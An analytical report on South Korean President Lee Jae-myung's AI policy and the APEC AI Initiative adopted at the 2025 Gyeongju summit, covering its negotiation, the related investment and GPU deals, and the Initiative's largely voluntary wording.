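# Lee Jae-myung's AI agenda as host of the 2025 APEC summit in Gyeongju

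## APEC, Korea's host year and Lee's AI policy before the summit

South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, chaired the annual leaders' meeting of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Gyeongju on 31 October and 1 November 2025. As host, Korea had chosen artificial intelligence and demographic change as the year's special themes, and the leaders adopted a document on each alongside their general declaration. The AI document, the "APEC Artificial Intelligence (AI) Initiative (2026-2030)" (APEC, 2025), was the forum's first common position on the technology. At home, Lee was pursuing a programme to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. The proposal for the APEC initiative and a good part of the domestic programme date from before Lee took office in June 2025.

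### How APEC works and what a host can do

APEC has 21 members on both sides of the Pacific, including the United States, China, Japan, Russia, Hong Kong and Taiwan, which takes part as Chinese Taipei. The forum calls its members "economies" because some do not recognise others as states. According to APEC's *How we work*, members decide by consensus, their views carry equal weight, and their decisions are not binding. APEC says that, unlike the World Trade Organization, it requires no treaty obligations. Members together pay about $5 million a year into a central budget that covers both the secretariat in Singapore and projects, so larger projects depend on voluntary contributions from individual governments.

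A different member hosts APEC each year. According to APEC's *Host Economy*, the host chairs the leaders' meeting, selected ministerial meetings and the meetings of senior officials, the civil servants who coordinate the forum's work between summits. Those officials meet formally four times a year and send recommendations to ministers and leaders. A host can therefore choose the year's theme, call together ministers who have never met in APEC before, and write the first draft of what the leaders will adopt. It cannot outvote other members, though, so any Korean text on AI had to be acceptable to the United States, China and Russia.

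Korea's theme for 2025 was "Building a Sustainable Tomorrow", with three priorities, Connect (trade and regional integration), Innovate (digital cooperation, including AI) and Prosper (areas including demographic change, clean energy, health and the position of women). Korea's slides for the first senior officials' meeting listed "Developing an Artificial Intelligence roadmap" among its plans (APEC, 2025).

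### The initiative before Lee

The first round of meetings ran in Gyeongju from 24 February to 9 March 2025. Korea proposed AI cooperation there as one of the year's two "key deliverables", the results a host wants to show by the summit. It offered guiding principles for using AI in an "inclusive and sustainable manner", according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *First Senior Officials’ Meeting of APEC 2025 Successfully Held in Gyeongju* (2025). The Korea Herald's *S. Korea to host APEC summit with focus on AI* (2025) noted that neither AI nor demographics had been a main focus of the forum before.

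At the time, President Yoon Suk Yeol was facing an impeachment trial over his declaration of martial law in December 2024. Lee Hyo-jin (2025) reported in *APEC preparations unaffected by impeachment crisis* that Ambassador Yoon Seong-mee, who chaired the senior officials, told reporters no delegation had asked her about it. The foreign ministry planned to develop its two proposals into a detailed document for the summit.

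By May the AI proposal had a name and an outline. APEC (2025) reported from the island of Jeju on 14 May that senior officials had considered next steps for "the proposed APEC AI Initiative", which would promote a shared outlook, capacity building and investment in sustainable AI infrastructure. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave more detail the same day in *APEC Second Senior Officials’ Meeting (SOM2) held in Jeju* (2025). The initiative had three strands: strategic direction for members' transition to AI, AI skills for governments, businesses, workers and consumers, and better conditions for investment in AI infrastructure. The ministry already expected these elements to form the basis of the leaders' document.

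Lee took office the following month and kept the design. In August his foreign minister, Cho Hyun, described the same three strands to officials and business people in Incheon, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Responding to Demographic Changes and AI Transformation through Robust Public-Private Collaboration* (2025). Cho linked infrastructure to private investment more explicitly than the May outline had, but the difference was only a phrase.

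In a statement carried by the government portal smartcity.go.kr (2025) after the summit, the presidential office said the new government had added the idea of an "AI basic society" and an Asia-Pacific AI Center for training and information-sharing, which Korea would set up and fund itself. This is the office's own account of its influence, but it fits the record, since neither item appears in the descriptions from the spring. The center was a new proposal, but the "basic society" was closer to a new name for an existing idea, because Korea had been asking for "inclusive" AI since March.

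### Lee's AI programme at home

Lee's domestic AI policy also combines what he inherited with what he added. On 8 September 2025 he launched the National AI Strategy Committee, a presidential body meant to direct AI policy across the government. Financial News' *President Lee* (2025) reported that he told the audience that becoming one of the top three AI nations was "a core survival strategy" and that hesitation would bring technological dependence, industrial decline and deeper inequality. His predecessor, Yoon Suk Yeol, had set the same target in September 2024, promising to reach it by 2027 as he launched his own AI committee, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Nation's Fate Hinges on AI... Committee as a Driving Force*. Lee had pledged in his campaign to turn that committee into a stronger one, and his cabinet approved the rules for the new committee on 2 September, according to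 Werner's *South Korea Establishes National AI Strategy Committee to Drive Innovation* (2025).

Lee gave the committee four principles, which The Asia Business Daily's *National AI Strategy Committee Launched* set out in detail:

- AI should be within everyone's reach, with the state helping disadvantaged people so that the technology does not widen existing gaps.
- Private firms should lead, and the government should back them with investment.
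- Laws and public services should become friendlier to AI. Lee called for an "AI-negative" perspective here, which is probably Korean regulatory shorthand for allowing whatever the law does not expressly forbid.
- New AI industries, infrastructure and training should benefit the regions as well as the capital.

The first principle leads to the AI basic society, Lee's term for a society in which everyone has access to AI and shares in its benefits. Abroad, he used the slogan "AI for all" for the same idea.

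The AI Basic Act, Korea's general law on AI, also predates Lee's presidency. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024 with 260 votes in favour, according to Seoulz's *Korea Leads Global AI Governance With Landmark Basic Act* (2026), and it took effect on 22 January 2026, nearly three months after the Gyeongju summit. It covers "high-impact" AI (used in credit evaluation and loan screening, for example), the safety of the most powerful models, and transparency in generative AI. Companies must tell users in advance that a product relies on high-impact or generative AI, and must label output that people could mistake for reality. The maximum fine for failing to label such output is 30 million won, about $20,400, according to Ynet's *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*. The US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration says that for at least the first year,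 the science ministry is generally holding back investigations and fines except where serious harm occurs, such as loss of life.

Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that Korean officials described the safety duties for frontier models as a world first. South Korea had already enacted these binding rules when Lee went to Gyeongju to promote an APEC text whose three strands were direction, skills and investment.

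The law has continued to face changes and criticism since. An amendment in force from 21 July 2026 requires public bodies to give priority consideration to AI products and supports people who have trouble using AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). ZDNet Korea's 김 (2026) reported in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that Lee's committee decided on 6 November 2026 to revise the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, with a separate law for defence and security, which the Act does not cover. Ten days later the same reporter, 김 (2026), relayed criticism in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* that companies still cannot tell who owes which duties, and that victims lack a clear route to redress when an AI system acts by itself and causes an accident.

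### The ministers' meeting in Incheon

As APEC host, Korea held the first APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting in Incheon on 4 August 2025. Its science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, chaired the meeting. All 21 members took part, though not all sent a minister. The United States sent Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. China sent a vice minister of industry and information technology, and Japan sent a vice minister of internal affairs and communications, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Adoption of Asia-Pacific AI and Digital Ministerial Declaration for Sustainable Growth* (2025). Officials had been working on the joint statement since February.

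In their statement (APEC, 2025), the ministers called for "secure adoption" of digital technologies "in a responsible manner". They asked for a human-centred approach to work and education, including lifelong learning, and for efforts to close digital divides within and between economies. They recommended upgrading digital infrastructure in ways that save energy, and wanted risk management strong enough to protect businesses, individuals and workers from digital threats. They seldom mentioned AI on its own, and repeatedly included "ICT and digital technologies such as AI" as one item in a longer list. Towards the end, they praised the Korean-led work on an AI initiative for APEC, which was due by the end of the year.

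The Asia Business Daily's *Senior Officials Including US White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* reported that the science ministry considered the statement significant because the United States and China had agreed on a direction for AI policy. The direction they agreed on is very general. The statement's verbs are "recognize", "encourage", "support" and "recommend", and no member committed to a task that could later be checked. One of the three sessions had dealt with deepfakes and misinformation, but neither word appears in the statement. Some delegations also raised the situations in Ukraine and Gaza, and others answered that APEC was not the place to resolve security questions. Korea put that exchange in a separate chair's statement, also published by APEC (2025), not the joint one.

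Kratsios set out the American position the next day, 5 August, at the Global Digital and AI Forum, which Korea hosted with the World Bank, although the White House titled the text as remarks to the ministerial meeting. Kratsios (2025), in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, offered packages of American chips and servers, cloud services, models, security systems and applications, fitted to each customer country and backed where necessary by federal loans, guarantees or equity. He promised that buyers would keep their "AI sovereignty" and data privacy, and that Washington would support open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves. He said each APEC economy could follow "the European model of fear and overregulation" and fall behind, or "take our offered handshake and make a deal". Progress, he said, lay in "sovereignty and independence,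 not global governance and technocratic control". Yoo (2025), in *'Take our offered handshake' and get US AI exports*, observed that Kratsios never mentioned China by name.

Korea wanted a regional text on AI and could not get one without American consent, while Kratsios was promoting country-by-country deals and warning against regulation. Korea's own Basic Act, not yet in force, takes a risk-based approach like that of the European Union's AI Act, according to Eichen in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. A light document about growth, skills and infrastructure was far easier to reconcile with the American position than anything resembling rules.

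### Lee at the United Nations

Lee spoke about AI at the UN General Assembly in New York on 23 September. It was his first visit to the Assembly as president, and Korea held the rotating presidency of the Security Council that month, as ANKASAM's *Lee to deliver address at U.N. General Assembly on Sept. 23* (2025) noted. In *Address by His Excellency Lee Jae Myung*, Lee (2025) said that countries that let the AI era drag them along would face a "dystopia of deepening polarization and inequality" and human rights abuses, while those that prepared could turn higher productivity into innovation and prosperity, and even strengthen direct democracy. He announced that Korea would share its vision through the APEC AI Initiative the following month, and said he wanted "AI for all" to become the international community's "new normal".

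The next day, Lee presided over a Security Council debate on AI. In his opening remarks, he compared the moment to the arrival of the nuclear threat eighty years earlier and called for new forms of governance to match, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Presides Over Security Council Open Debate*. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, then told the Council that scientists still do not know how to design AI that will reliably follow instructions and not harm people. Speaking after him, Lee cited another AI pioneer, Geoffrey Hinton, who has likened today's AI to a cute tiger cub. Lee said the cub might grow up to devour us, or it might become a companion like the tiger in the film *KPop Demon Hunters*.

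The rest of the statement is available in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript, and in a second translation, The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Jaemyung's Opening Remarks at the UN Security Council Open Debate*. Lee listed AI's possible benefits for growth, health, food, education, the monitoring of weapons of mass destruction and faster delivery of humanitarian aid. He also warned of a "silicon curtain", a technological divide worse than the Iron Curtain, and of an arms race driven by AI. He argued that if AI did bring humanity down, the likely reason would be a failure to agree on common global norms. He thought turning the technology back was neither possible nor realistic, so countries should compete for their own interest while cooperating for everyone's.

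Lee also spoke of AI escaping human control, or "losing control" in the other translation. He expected disinformation, terrorism and cyberattacks to follow. Those are mostly things people do with AI, whereas Bengio had been talking about systems that nobody can steer any more. Still, a head of government had raised loss of control and human extinction in the Security Council, which gives a baseline for what he said in Gyeongju five weeks later.

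He then presented the APEC AI Initiative as part of Korea's answer, alongside its work on military AI and the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, which had named safety, innovation and inclusion as its goals. The initiative, as Korean officials had described it since May, matched innovation and inclusion much better than safety. Not everyone had agreed to it yet. Four days before the leaders met, senior officials were still discussing it as Korea's "proposed" initiative, according to Scoop's *APEC Senior Officials Forge Common Ground Ahead Of Leaders’ Meeting*. Korean negotiators worked through the night to bring the United States, China, Japan and Russia to a common text, according to the presidential office's account on smartcity.go.kr.

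## What Lee said in Gyeongju, and the case for Korea as an AI hub

Lee talked about AI at all four of his main public appearances in Gyeongju: a speech to business leaders on 29 October, the opening of the leaders' meeting on 31 October, and its second session and a closing press conference on 1 November. He made much the same argument each time, saying that AI would drive growth, that some economies risked missing out, that everyone should have access, and that Korea would share what it had learned. Over the same days, his AI adviser and Korean business leaders made a bolder case for Korea as the place in Asia to build and test AI, and American companies announced large investments and chip sales.

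### The speech to business leaders

Lee began his speech to the APEC CEO Summit, the business conference held alongside the leaders' meeting, with trade. According to Financial News, he praised the APEC business travel card and the forum's cross-border privacy rules as ideas that had come from companies. He admitted that with protectionism rising, words like "cooperation" and "inclusive growth" might sound hollow. His main answer was closer cooperation on supply chains.

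He then called AI the core of innovation today. According to Financial News' *Lee Proposes 'AI Initiative'* (2025), he listed Korea's work so far: talks with trade ministers in May about AI in customs, the national AI committee, the coming AI Basic Act, and the government's "AI Highway" programme to build computing infrastructure. He said he would propose an "AI for All Initiative" at the summit and hoped it would become "a new standard for APEC". The Asia Business Daily (2025) translated the phrase as "new normal", which he had also used at the United Nations in September.

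Lee also compared AI to Cheomseongdae, an ancient observatory in Gyeongju that he described as the oldest in the East. He said that just as the observatory had read the movement of the stars as data, AI would become an "engine of intelligence" offering humanity new insight and direction.

Lee's offer to share Korea's experience was concrete but small. In August Korea had set up an APEC Future Prosperity Fund with $1 million, and only part of the fund's work concerns AI. It is meant to support digital skills and exchanges for young people, research on demographic and environmental issues, startups and technical training.

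### The leaders' meeting and the press conference

When Lee opened the leaders' meeting two days later, he said AI brought "both unprecedented challenges and unprecedented opportunities", according to APEC (2025). APEC's summary does not include any explanation of what the challenges were. He spoke mostly about trade, the forum's history and *hwabaek*, a tradition of consensus from the ancient kingdom of Silla.

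He said much more about AI on 1 November, in a session on AI, demographic change and the cultural industries. Chinese President Xi Jinping and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attended, according to Free Malaysia Today's *South Korea’s Lee hopes to tackle AI, demographic issues at Apec summit*. Lee declared that Korea would realise a "Global AI Basic Society", in which all of humanity could benefit equally from technological progress, Financial News reported. This extended his domestic idea of an AI basic society to the world.

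But most of the policies he listed were domestic. Korea would build large data centres, train people, support its AI industry and improve regulation so that "global companies can freely innovate". For the region he offered the APEC AI Initiative and the Asia-Pacific AI Center, which he said would help economies exchange policies and narrow the gaps between them. *President Lee Presides Over APEC Summit Retreat Session* (Seo, 2025) reports that he also proposed using AI to deal with low birth rates and ageing.

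Lee saw no conflict between making Korea a top-three AI power and spreading the benefits to everyone. GMA Integrated News' *South Korea's Lee Jae Myung pushes for AI-driven society in APEC Summit* (2025) quoted him as saying that the foremost principle was a society where "technological innovation fosters inclusive growth". But making Korea an AI power does not spread the benefits by itself. A data centre near Seoul does little for a small business in Papua New Guinea, also an APEC member, unless someone pays for access, training and local infrastructure. The Center was Lee's main answer to that problem.

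At the closing press conference, Lee announced that the leaders had adopted the Gyeongju Declaration, the AI Initiative and a framework on demographic change. He said they had argued mainly over whether to include a chapter on trade and investment, according to The Asia Business Daily. Jung's *APEC 2025 highlights S. Korea as global connector* (2025) reported that he called the documents a "collective achievement". But in the remarks relayed by Bizhankook's *APEC 'Gyeongju Declaration' Adopted, President Lee Urges US-China Cooperation for Peace* (2025), he spoke mostly about North Korea and relations with the United States, China and Japan, and barely mentioned AI.

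### Safety and misuse

In press and APEC accounts of the four appearances, Lee referred to risk only twice, both times briefly. He mentioned "unprecedented challenges" in his opening remarks, and he told business leaders that the AI Basic Act aimed to balance industrial development with "the responsible use of AI". The accounts include no mention of the loss of control, misuse or arms race he had warned of at the Security Council five weeks earlier.

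His choice of images changed as well. He mentioned the film *KPop Demon Hunters* again in Gyeongju, but this time for the way its stars and fans unite against darkness, according to The Korea Times' *Lee welcomes business leaders, emphasizes 'wisdom of connection' for world economy* (2025). His image for AI was now an observatory, which is less threatening than the tiger cub he had used in New York. He still raised inequality, but in milder terms. In September he had spoken of a "dystopia", and now he spoke of a gap that an AI centre could help to close.

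The setting probably explains much of this. The Security Council deals with threats to peace, whereas APEC is a forum on trade and growth, where a warning about human extinction would not have helped Lee win every member's consent to his AI text. Still, he had pressed the Security Council for common norms on AI, and in Gyeongju he chaired a meeting that included both leading AI powers.

### Who called Korea a hub

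In Gyeongju, Lee mostly talked about Korea becoming one of the top three AI powers and a good place for foreign companies to innovate. Others used the labels "test bed" and "hub". *Lee's San Francisco declaration casts Korea as hub* (Ji, 2026) reported that Lee adopted them in San Francisco the following July.

Chey Tae-won, who chaired SK Group, the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry and the CEO Summit, described Korea as a "testbed" for AI. At an AI forum on 28 October, he said that rapid progress would create bottlenecks around the world, and that Korea could be the place to solve them because it had adapted quickly to the internet and mobile phones. He said Korean models might not always match those of the biggest technology companies, but could be efficient and cheap enough to set an example for other countries, according to The Korea Times (2025).

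Chey made a similar case to Bloomberg TV, saying that Korea had fewer resources than the United States or China but was a good place to test "physical AI" (AI that operates robots and other machines), biotechnology and even regulation. The Korea Times' *APEC 2025* (2025) reported that he also acknowledged "some bubbles" in the industry and said AI cost too much for now. Chey had a commercial interest in promoting Korea as an AI hub, because SK's chip company sells memory to Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors, and SK was about to become one of Nvidia's large customers in Korea.

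At the same forum, Ha Jung-woo, Lee's senior secretary for AI, set out what The Korea Times summarised as the government's plan to make Korea the AI capital of Asia. Ha pointed to Korea's technology infrastructure, advanced manufacturing and popular culture, and to recent agreements with the investment company BlackRock and with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. He also said the state's AI budget would more than triple. Like Lee, he promised "people-centered, inclusive AI" whose benefits Korea would share with the world.

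Chips are the strongest part of the case. Samsung and SK hynix make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need, and Nvidia promised that week to buy more of it. Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, said at the forum that this memory was Korea's contribution to a supply chain no country could build alone. But he said the cloud technologies came from the United States. Supplying an essential part gives Korea bargaining power, but companies can still train and run their models elsewhere.

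Korea has a stronger case in physical AI, because its factories offer places to use such systems and could supply production data to train them. The science ministry planned to speed up the use of physical AI in manufacturing, shipping and logistics in 2026, according to MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025). The claim about quick adoption is weaker, since Chey supported it mainly with examples of earlier technologies.

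MLex put the government's 2026 AI budget at 9.9 trillion won ($6.7 billion), nearly triple the year before, so Ha's "more than" was a slight overstatement. Five companies were to develop a Korean foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can build on. The government wanted it to rank among the world's ten best and planned to release it as open source.

### The deals of the week

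Lee met Garman after his speech on 29 October. AWS promised to invest more than $5 billion in Korea by 2031, including new AI data centres in Incheon and Gyeonggi province, on top of $4 billion it had announced for Ulsan in June. This was a record for investment in new facilities in Korea, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Meets Global Business Leaders First... Receives Major AI Investment Gift*. Lee told Garman he hoped Amazon would strengthen its partnerships with Korean companies.

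Seven foreign companies, including AWS, then announced investments of $9 billion over five years. That total appears to include the AWS money, but it also covers cars, displays, medical devices and batteries, so not all of it is for AI. The Korean government budgeted more for AI in 2026 alone than AWS promised to spend by 2031. The choice of sites also fits poorly with Lee's principle that AI infrastructure should benefit the regions as well as the capital. Incheon and Gyeonggi both adjoin Seoul, whereas Ulsan is in the southeast.

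The United States and Korea signed a Technology Prosperity Deal the same day, a memorandum on cooperation in advanced technology. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon attended the signing with Michael Kratsios, the White House official who had urged APEC members in August to "make a deal", The Asia Business Daily reported. So on the day Lee promised to lead the way in multilateral cooperation, his government also took up the bilateral cooperation that Washington preferred. Korea could promote a regional AI text and still want good terms with the country that supplied its processors.

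On 31 October, Lee met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the heads of Samsung, SK, Hyundai Motor and Naver. Nvidia pledged to sell Korea about 260,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. The science ministry assigned about 50,000 to public projects and more than 200,000 to companies including those four groups, according to EconoTimes' *South Korea’s Bae Says Nvidia Reaffirmed 260,000-GPU Plan* (2026). Nvidia said Korean cloud providers, including Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao, would get the first 13,000, with the rest following over several years. The government has been paying for its share.

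### What had arrived by late 2026

Huang's resignation in November 2026 unexpectedly tested the Nvidia plan. The science ministry held an emergency meeting the next day. 안 (2026) reported in *과기정통부, 2차관 주재 긴급 점검회의⋯"GPU 공급 차질 無"* that Nvidia's Korean office told officials the GPU supply was the company's commitment, not one person's. The ministry found no disruption and did not set up a task force.

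Bae then published figures for the government's part, which 안 (2026) reported in *배경훈 부총리 "젠슨 황 사임에도 GPU 공급·협력 계속"*. The figures did not cover the companies' much larger part.

| Part of the plan | Planned GPUs | Position in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct government purchases | about 35,000 | about 21,000 secured, 14,000 due by early 2027 |
| National AI Computing Center | 15,000 | separate purchase under way |
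| Companies | about 210,000 | Nvidia reaffirmed the plan; Bae gave no delivery count |

A year after the summit, the government had secured about two-fifths of its own 50,000 GPUs, or 8% of the full 260,000. That is not necessarily late for a plan spread over several years. The Korea Times' *Nvidia reaffirms planned GPU supply to S. Korea despite Huang's exit* (2026) described the commitment as "up to 260,000", whereas the original announcement was for more than 260,000, though this may only be loose wording.

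The government's numbers express computing power in units of one Nvidia model, the B200, so they are not counts of physical chips either. In June 2026 the ministry chose three companies to buy and run 9,704 GPUs: 7,688 B300s and 2,016 of the newer Vera Rubin chips, according to *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급* (최, 2026). In late November, Edaily's *B200 1.9만장·베라 루빈 국내 도입…NIPA, 내년 AI 산업 풀스택 지원* (2026) put the year's purchases at about 19,000 B200 equivalents and reported that Vera Rubin systems had reached Korea. If both figures describe the same purchase, each new chip counts as roughly two B200s. This is a reasonable way to measure computing power, but it means the government can reach 50,000 with far fewer than 50,000 chips.

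The government spent 1.5 trillion won on 13,000 GPUs in the first round and 2.08 trillion won on 9,704 in the second, so the price per chip rose from about 115 million won to 214 million. Per B200 equivalent, though, the second round cost about 109 million won, so the government seems to have paid a similar price for computing power. The ministry said higher memory and storage prices had pushed up its costs, but expensive memory also benefits two Korean companies, Samsung and SK hynix.

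The AWS pledge runs to 2031, so its first year says little about whether the company will keep it.

### Dependence and electricity

In September 2025 Lee had warned that hesitating over AI would lead to technological dependence. The Gyeongju deals suggest that moving fast can also lead to dependence, because Korea's quickest way to get more computing power was to buy American processors and invite in an American cloud company. Officials rushed to reassure people after Huang's resignation, which showed how much the plan relied on one supplier.

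In reply, officials said they were considering a wider range of AI processors, according to 이 (2026), in *젠슨 황 사임에 정부 긴급 대응···GPU 26만장 공급 차질 차단*. Shortly before the resignation, Ha, by then vice-chair of the national AI committee, said he was not very worried about the delivery schedule. He presented Korean-made AI chips, data centres and physical AI as new strengths, according to Edaily's *하정우 "엔비디아 GPU 26만장 공급 우려 無…韓 지능 수출국 도약"* (2026).

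One joint project with Nvidia would connect Korean AI chips to the company's platform through NVLink, its technology for linking processors. That could help Korean chip designers find customers, but it would leave Nvidia at the centre of the system.

Korea's case is stronger on cloud services. The three companies that the ministry chose in June, Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group, are all Korean, so the publicly funded GPUs do not depend on AWS. AWS offers local infrastructure in its own data centres, which Garman called "secure, sovereign by design". Local servers can keep data in Korea, but an American company would still own the service.

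Electricity is a separate problem. A server with eight B200s can draw about 14 kilowatts, so 260,000 of them would need nearly half a gigawatt before cooling, or around half the output of a large nuclear reactor. At the next CEO Summit, in Shenzhen in November 2026, Lee said that even excellent AI was hard to use in industry without advanced chips and a stable energy supply, according to iNews24. He called for an international system to spot supply-chain threats early and for joint efforts to secure energy and critical minerals. Such cooperation could protect Korea's fuel imports, but Korea would still have to build the power plants and transmission lines for its data centres.

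## The AI text the leaders adopted

The chip orders and data centres were Korea's own arrangements with companies. On 1 November 2025, the leaders of APEC's 21 members jointly adopted two texts on AI: one paragraph of the Gyeongju Declaration, and the APEC AI Initiative, a separate plan for 2026 to 2030.

In paragraph 15 of the declaration, which APEC (2025) published the same day, the leaders recognise AI's potential to "fundamentally reshape economies worldwide" and endorse the Initiative as "a joint step". They call for more work on security and reliability, and encourage members to look for ways to let everyone take part in "the AI-driven economy". Apart from the endorsement, most of the paragraph repeats the Initiative, often word for word. Elsewhere in the declaration, the leaders say AI can help with trade procedures, the cultural industries, energy and health care.

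The foreign and trade ministers were a little more specific than the leaders. In APEC's *Joint Ministerial Statement* (2025), they singled out customs and encouraged members to discuss voluntary exchanges on AI standards that affect trade. The leaders' two texts do not mention technical standards for AI.

### Three objectives, three goals

The Initiative, as published by APEC, begins with three objectives. The first is economic growth through AI innovation and "secure, accessible and reliable AI ecosystems for all". The second is for every economy to participate meaningfully in the change, supported by cooperation and training. The third is to encourage AI development by investing in infrastructure and "leveraging energy and efficient technologies", which probably should read "energy-efficient technologies". Three goals, lettered A to C, turn these objectives into actions and match the three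 strands that Korean officials had outlined in May: direction, skills and investment.

Under Goal A, the leaders encourage each economy to review its readiness for AI and the effects of AI so that it can choose its priorities. These reviews are voluntary, and the Initiative prescribes no method and contains no request to publish the results. Members are also to voluntarily exchange policies and good practice, and to explore cross-border partnerships between governments and companies, especially for small firms. The last action under this goal, headed "Secure and Reliable Adoption", is the closest the Initiative comes to addressing AI safety. In its single sentence, members promise to "continue efforts" on security, accessibility, trustworthiness and reliability.

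Goal B, on skills, is the longest and most detailed. It covers four groups and then the region as a whole:

- Governments should train their staff and use AI to improve public services.
- Companies, including small ones and startups, should get help to adopt AI in ways that suit their sector.
- Workers should have lifelong learning and support in finding jobs as AI changes the labour market.
- The general public should gain basic digital skills and learn about "responsible use of AI", which the leaders expect to strengthen consumer confidence.

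So the one mention of responsibility concerns the people who use AI, and the Initiative has no counterpart for the companies that develop it.

Lee's ideas are easiest to recognise here. The leaders describe the goal as a foundation for "a society where everyone benefits from technological advancements", a phrase they also use in paragraph 15. That is close to Lee's definition of an AI basic society, though the term appears in neither text. His slogan appears only within longer phrases such as "the benefits of AI for all".

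Goal C concerns infrastructure, meaning cloud computing, data centres, power stations and grids. Under this goal, governments should make investment easier and upgrade digital networks without wasting energy. Companies should invest voluntarily and use AI to forecast demand and manage energy systems. The two sides should then discuss sharing the cost of new projects. The Initiative creates no fund for this work, so a poorer economy that wants a data centre still has to find an investor.

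### What a member has to do

The Initiative's wording leaves members almost entirely free to decide what to do. "Encourage" or "encouraged" appears ten times, and most of the other actions begin with words like "promote", "support", "facilitate" or "explore". In one firmer instruction, members are to "take appropriate measures" to upgrade their digital infrastructure, which the ministers who met in Incheon in August had only recommended. But each member still decides what is appropriate, and in the closing paragraph the leaders promise to respect "flexible implementation approaches".

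The definite commitments are about procedure. Two APEC groups, the Digital Economy Steering Group and the Telecommunications and Information Working Group, will review progress at their joint meeting every year, with a final review in 2030. The Steering Group will also include the results in its annual report to the year's last meeting of senior officials. That report mainly covers APEC's older, broader roadmap for the internet and the digital economy.

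The Initiative does not strictly require economies to report their progress. The leaders wrote only that the reviews "should include sharing information" on what economies have done, and there is no penalty for reporting nothing. The Initiative also has no reporting form, indicators or starting figures for measuring progress. Suppose that by 2027, when Viet Nam hosts APEC, Chile has trained several thousand civil servants to use AI but has not reviewed its readiness or attracted any new data centres. Its delegates could describe the training at the joint meeting and leave out the rest.

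The meeting is also short. In 2025 the two groups met jointly for one morning, 29 July, according to the agenda in a delegation report from Taiwan's government. If the morning session lasted about three hours and all 21 members spoke, each had less than nine minutes, even if the groups discussed nothing else.

Voluntary goals are normal for APEC, and officials who meet every year may want to have progress to report. But a voluntary goal can still be measurable. In their Gyeongju statement, the foreign and trade ministers aimed to make doing business in the region 20% easier by 2035. The AI Initiative has no such figure, so reviewers in 2030 will be able to list activities but will have no agreed way to judge whether the plan worked.

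### The clause on the Asia-Pacific AI Center

The only concrete institution in the Initiative is Korean. At the end of goal B, the leaders "acknowledge Korea's decision as host economy to establish an Asia-Pacific AI Center". They specify that it will be "self-funded and independently operated by Korea" and that its purpose is training, innovation and information sharing in the region. They also acknowledge "similar initiatives and efforts of other economies".

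"Acknowledge" is a cautious verb in this kind of document. The leaders "endorse" the Initiative itself, and in the same week their ministers "welcome" a new APEC Centre of Excellence for Paperless Trade, but neither verb is used for the AI Center, which does not have APEC in its name. Members neither pay for the Center nor run it, and Korea could have opened it without their consent. Korea gained a mention in a leaders' document, which may help it persuade other governments to send trainees and share information. Paragraph 15 refers only to "regional cooperation" and does not name the Center. Yi (2026) reported in *Lee urges APEC leaders to back renewed talks with North Korea* that the Center was still being set up a year later.

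Even this much was apparently hard to get. In Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition for the AI Hub Amid Rival Bids* (2026), an unnamed APEC official recalled that "some countries opposed it" and credited the agreement to all-night efforts by Oh Hyun-joo, a deputy director of Korea's National Security Office. The article does not identify the countries or their reasons. It also places the clause in the joint declaration rather than the Initiative, and calls the Center an international body, although Korea alone will run it. The article was published more than six months after the summit and celebrates the government's negotiating skill, so it may overstate the difficulty.

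The wording is still consistent with a compromise. "Self-funded" would reassure a member worried about the cost, and "independently operated" would suit one that did not want a new APEC institution in Korea. The reference to similar efforts elsewhere would help any member planning its own centre. This is an inference from the text, since no delegation has explained its position in the published accounts.

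### The last night

Negotiators finished the declaration at around 7:30 a.m. on 1 November, about four hours before the summit ended, according to Korea Economic Daily's *"Trade and investment lead Asia-Pacific prosperity"*. Financial News' *'Gyeongju Declaration' Omits Multilateral Free Trade Language* (2025) puts the finish at six hours before Lee announced the result. President Donald Trump had already left Korea, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent represented the United States at the adoption.

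Most of the argument was about trade, as Lee said afterwards. American opposition kept support for the World Trade Organization out of the declaration, according to Adnkronos' *APEC Leaders Adopt Declaration without WTO Reference* (2025), and the ministers' statement included a milder reference instead.

Much less is known about the talks on AI. The presidential office said Korean negotiators had also worked through the night on the AI text, but it did not disclose which phrases were in dispute. The public record has no drafts that would show this, only the outlines from the spring and summer and the finished text.

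### What the Initiative leaves out

The Initiative does not contain the words "safety", "risk", "governance", "regulation" or "inclusive". Comparing it with two earlier statements and one later one shows which of these omissions were new. The *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), published by the UK government, came out of a summit that Korea and Britain held in May 2024. APEC's digital ministers adopted the other two statements, in Incheon in August 2025 and in Chengdu, China, in July 2026 (APEC, 2026).

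| Word | Seoul, May 2024 | Incheon, August 2025 | AI Initiative, November 2025 | Chengdu, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe, safety | yes | yes | no | yes |
| risk | yes | yes | no | yes |
| governance | yes | yes, on digital matters generally | no | no |
| regulation | no | no | no | no |
| inclusive | yes | only in the title of an older plan | no | no |

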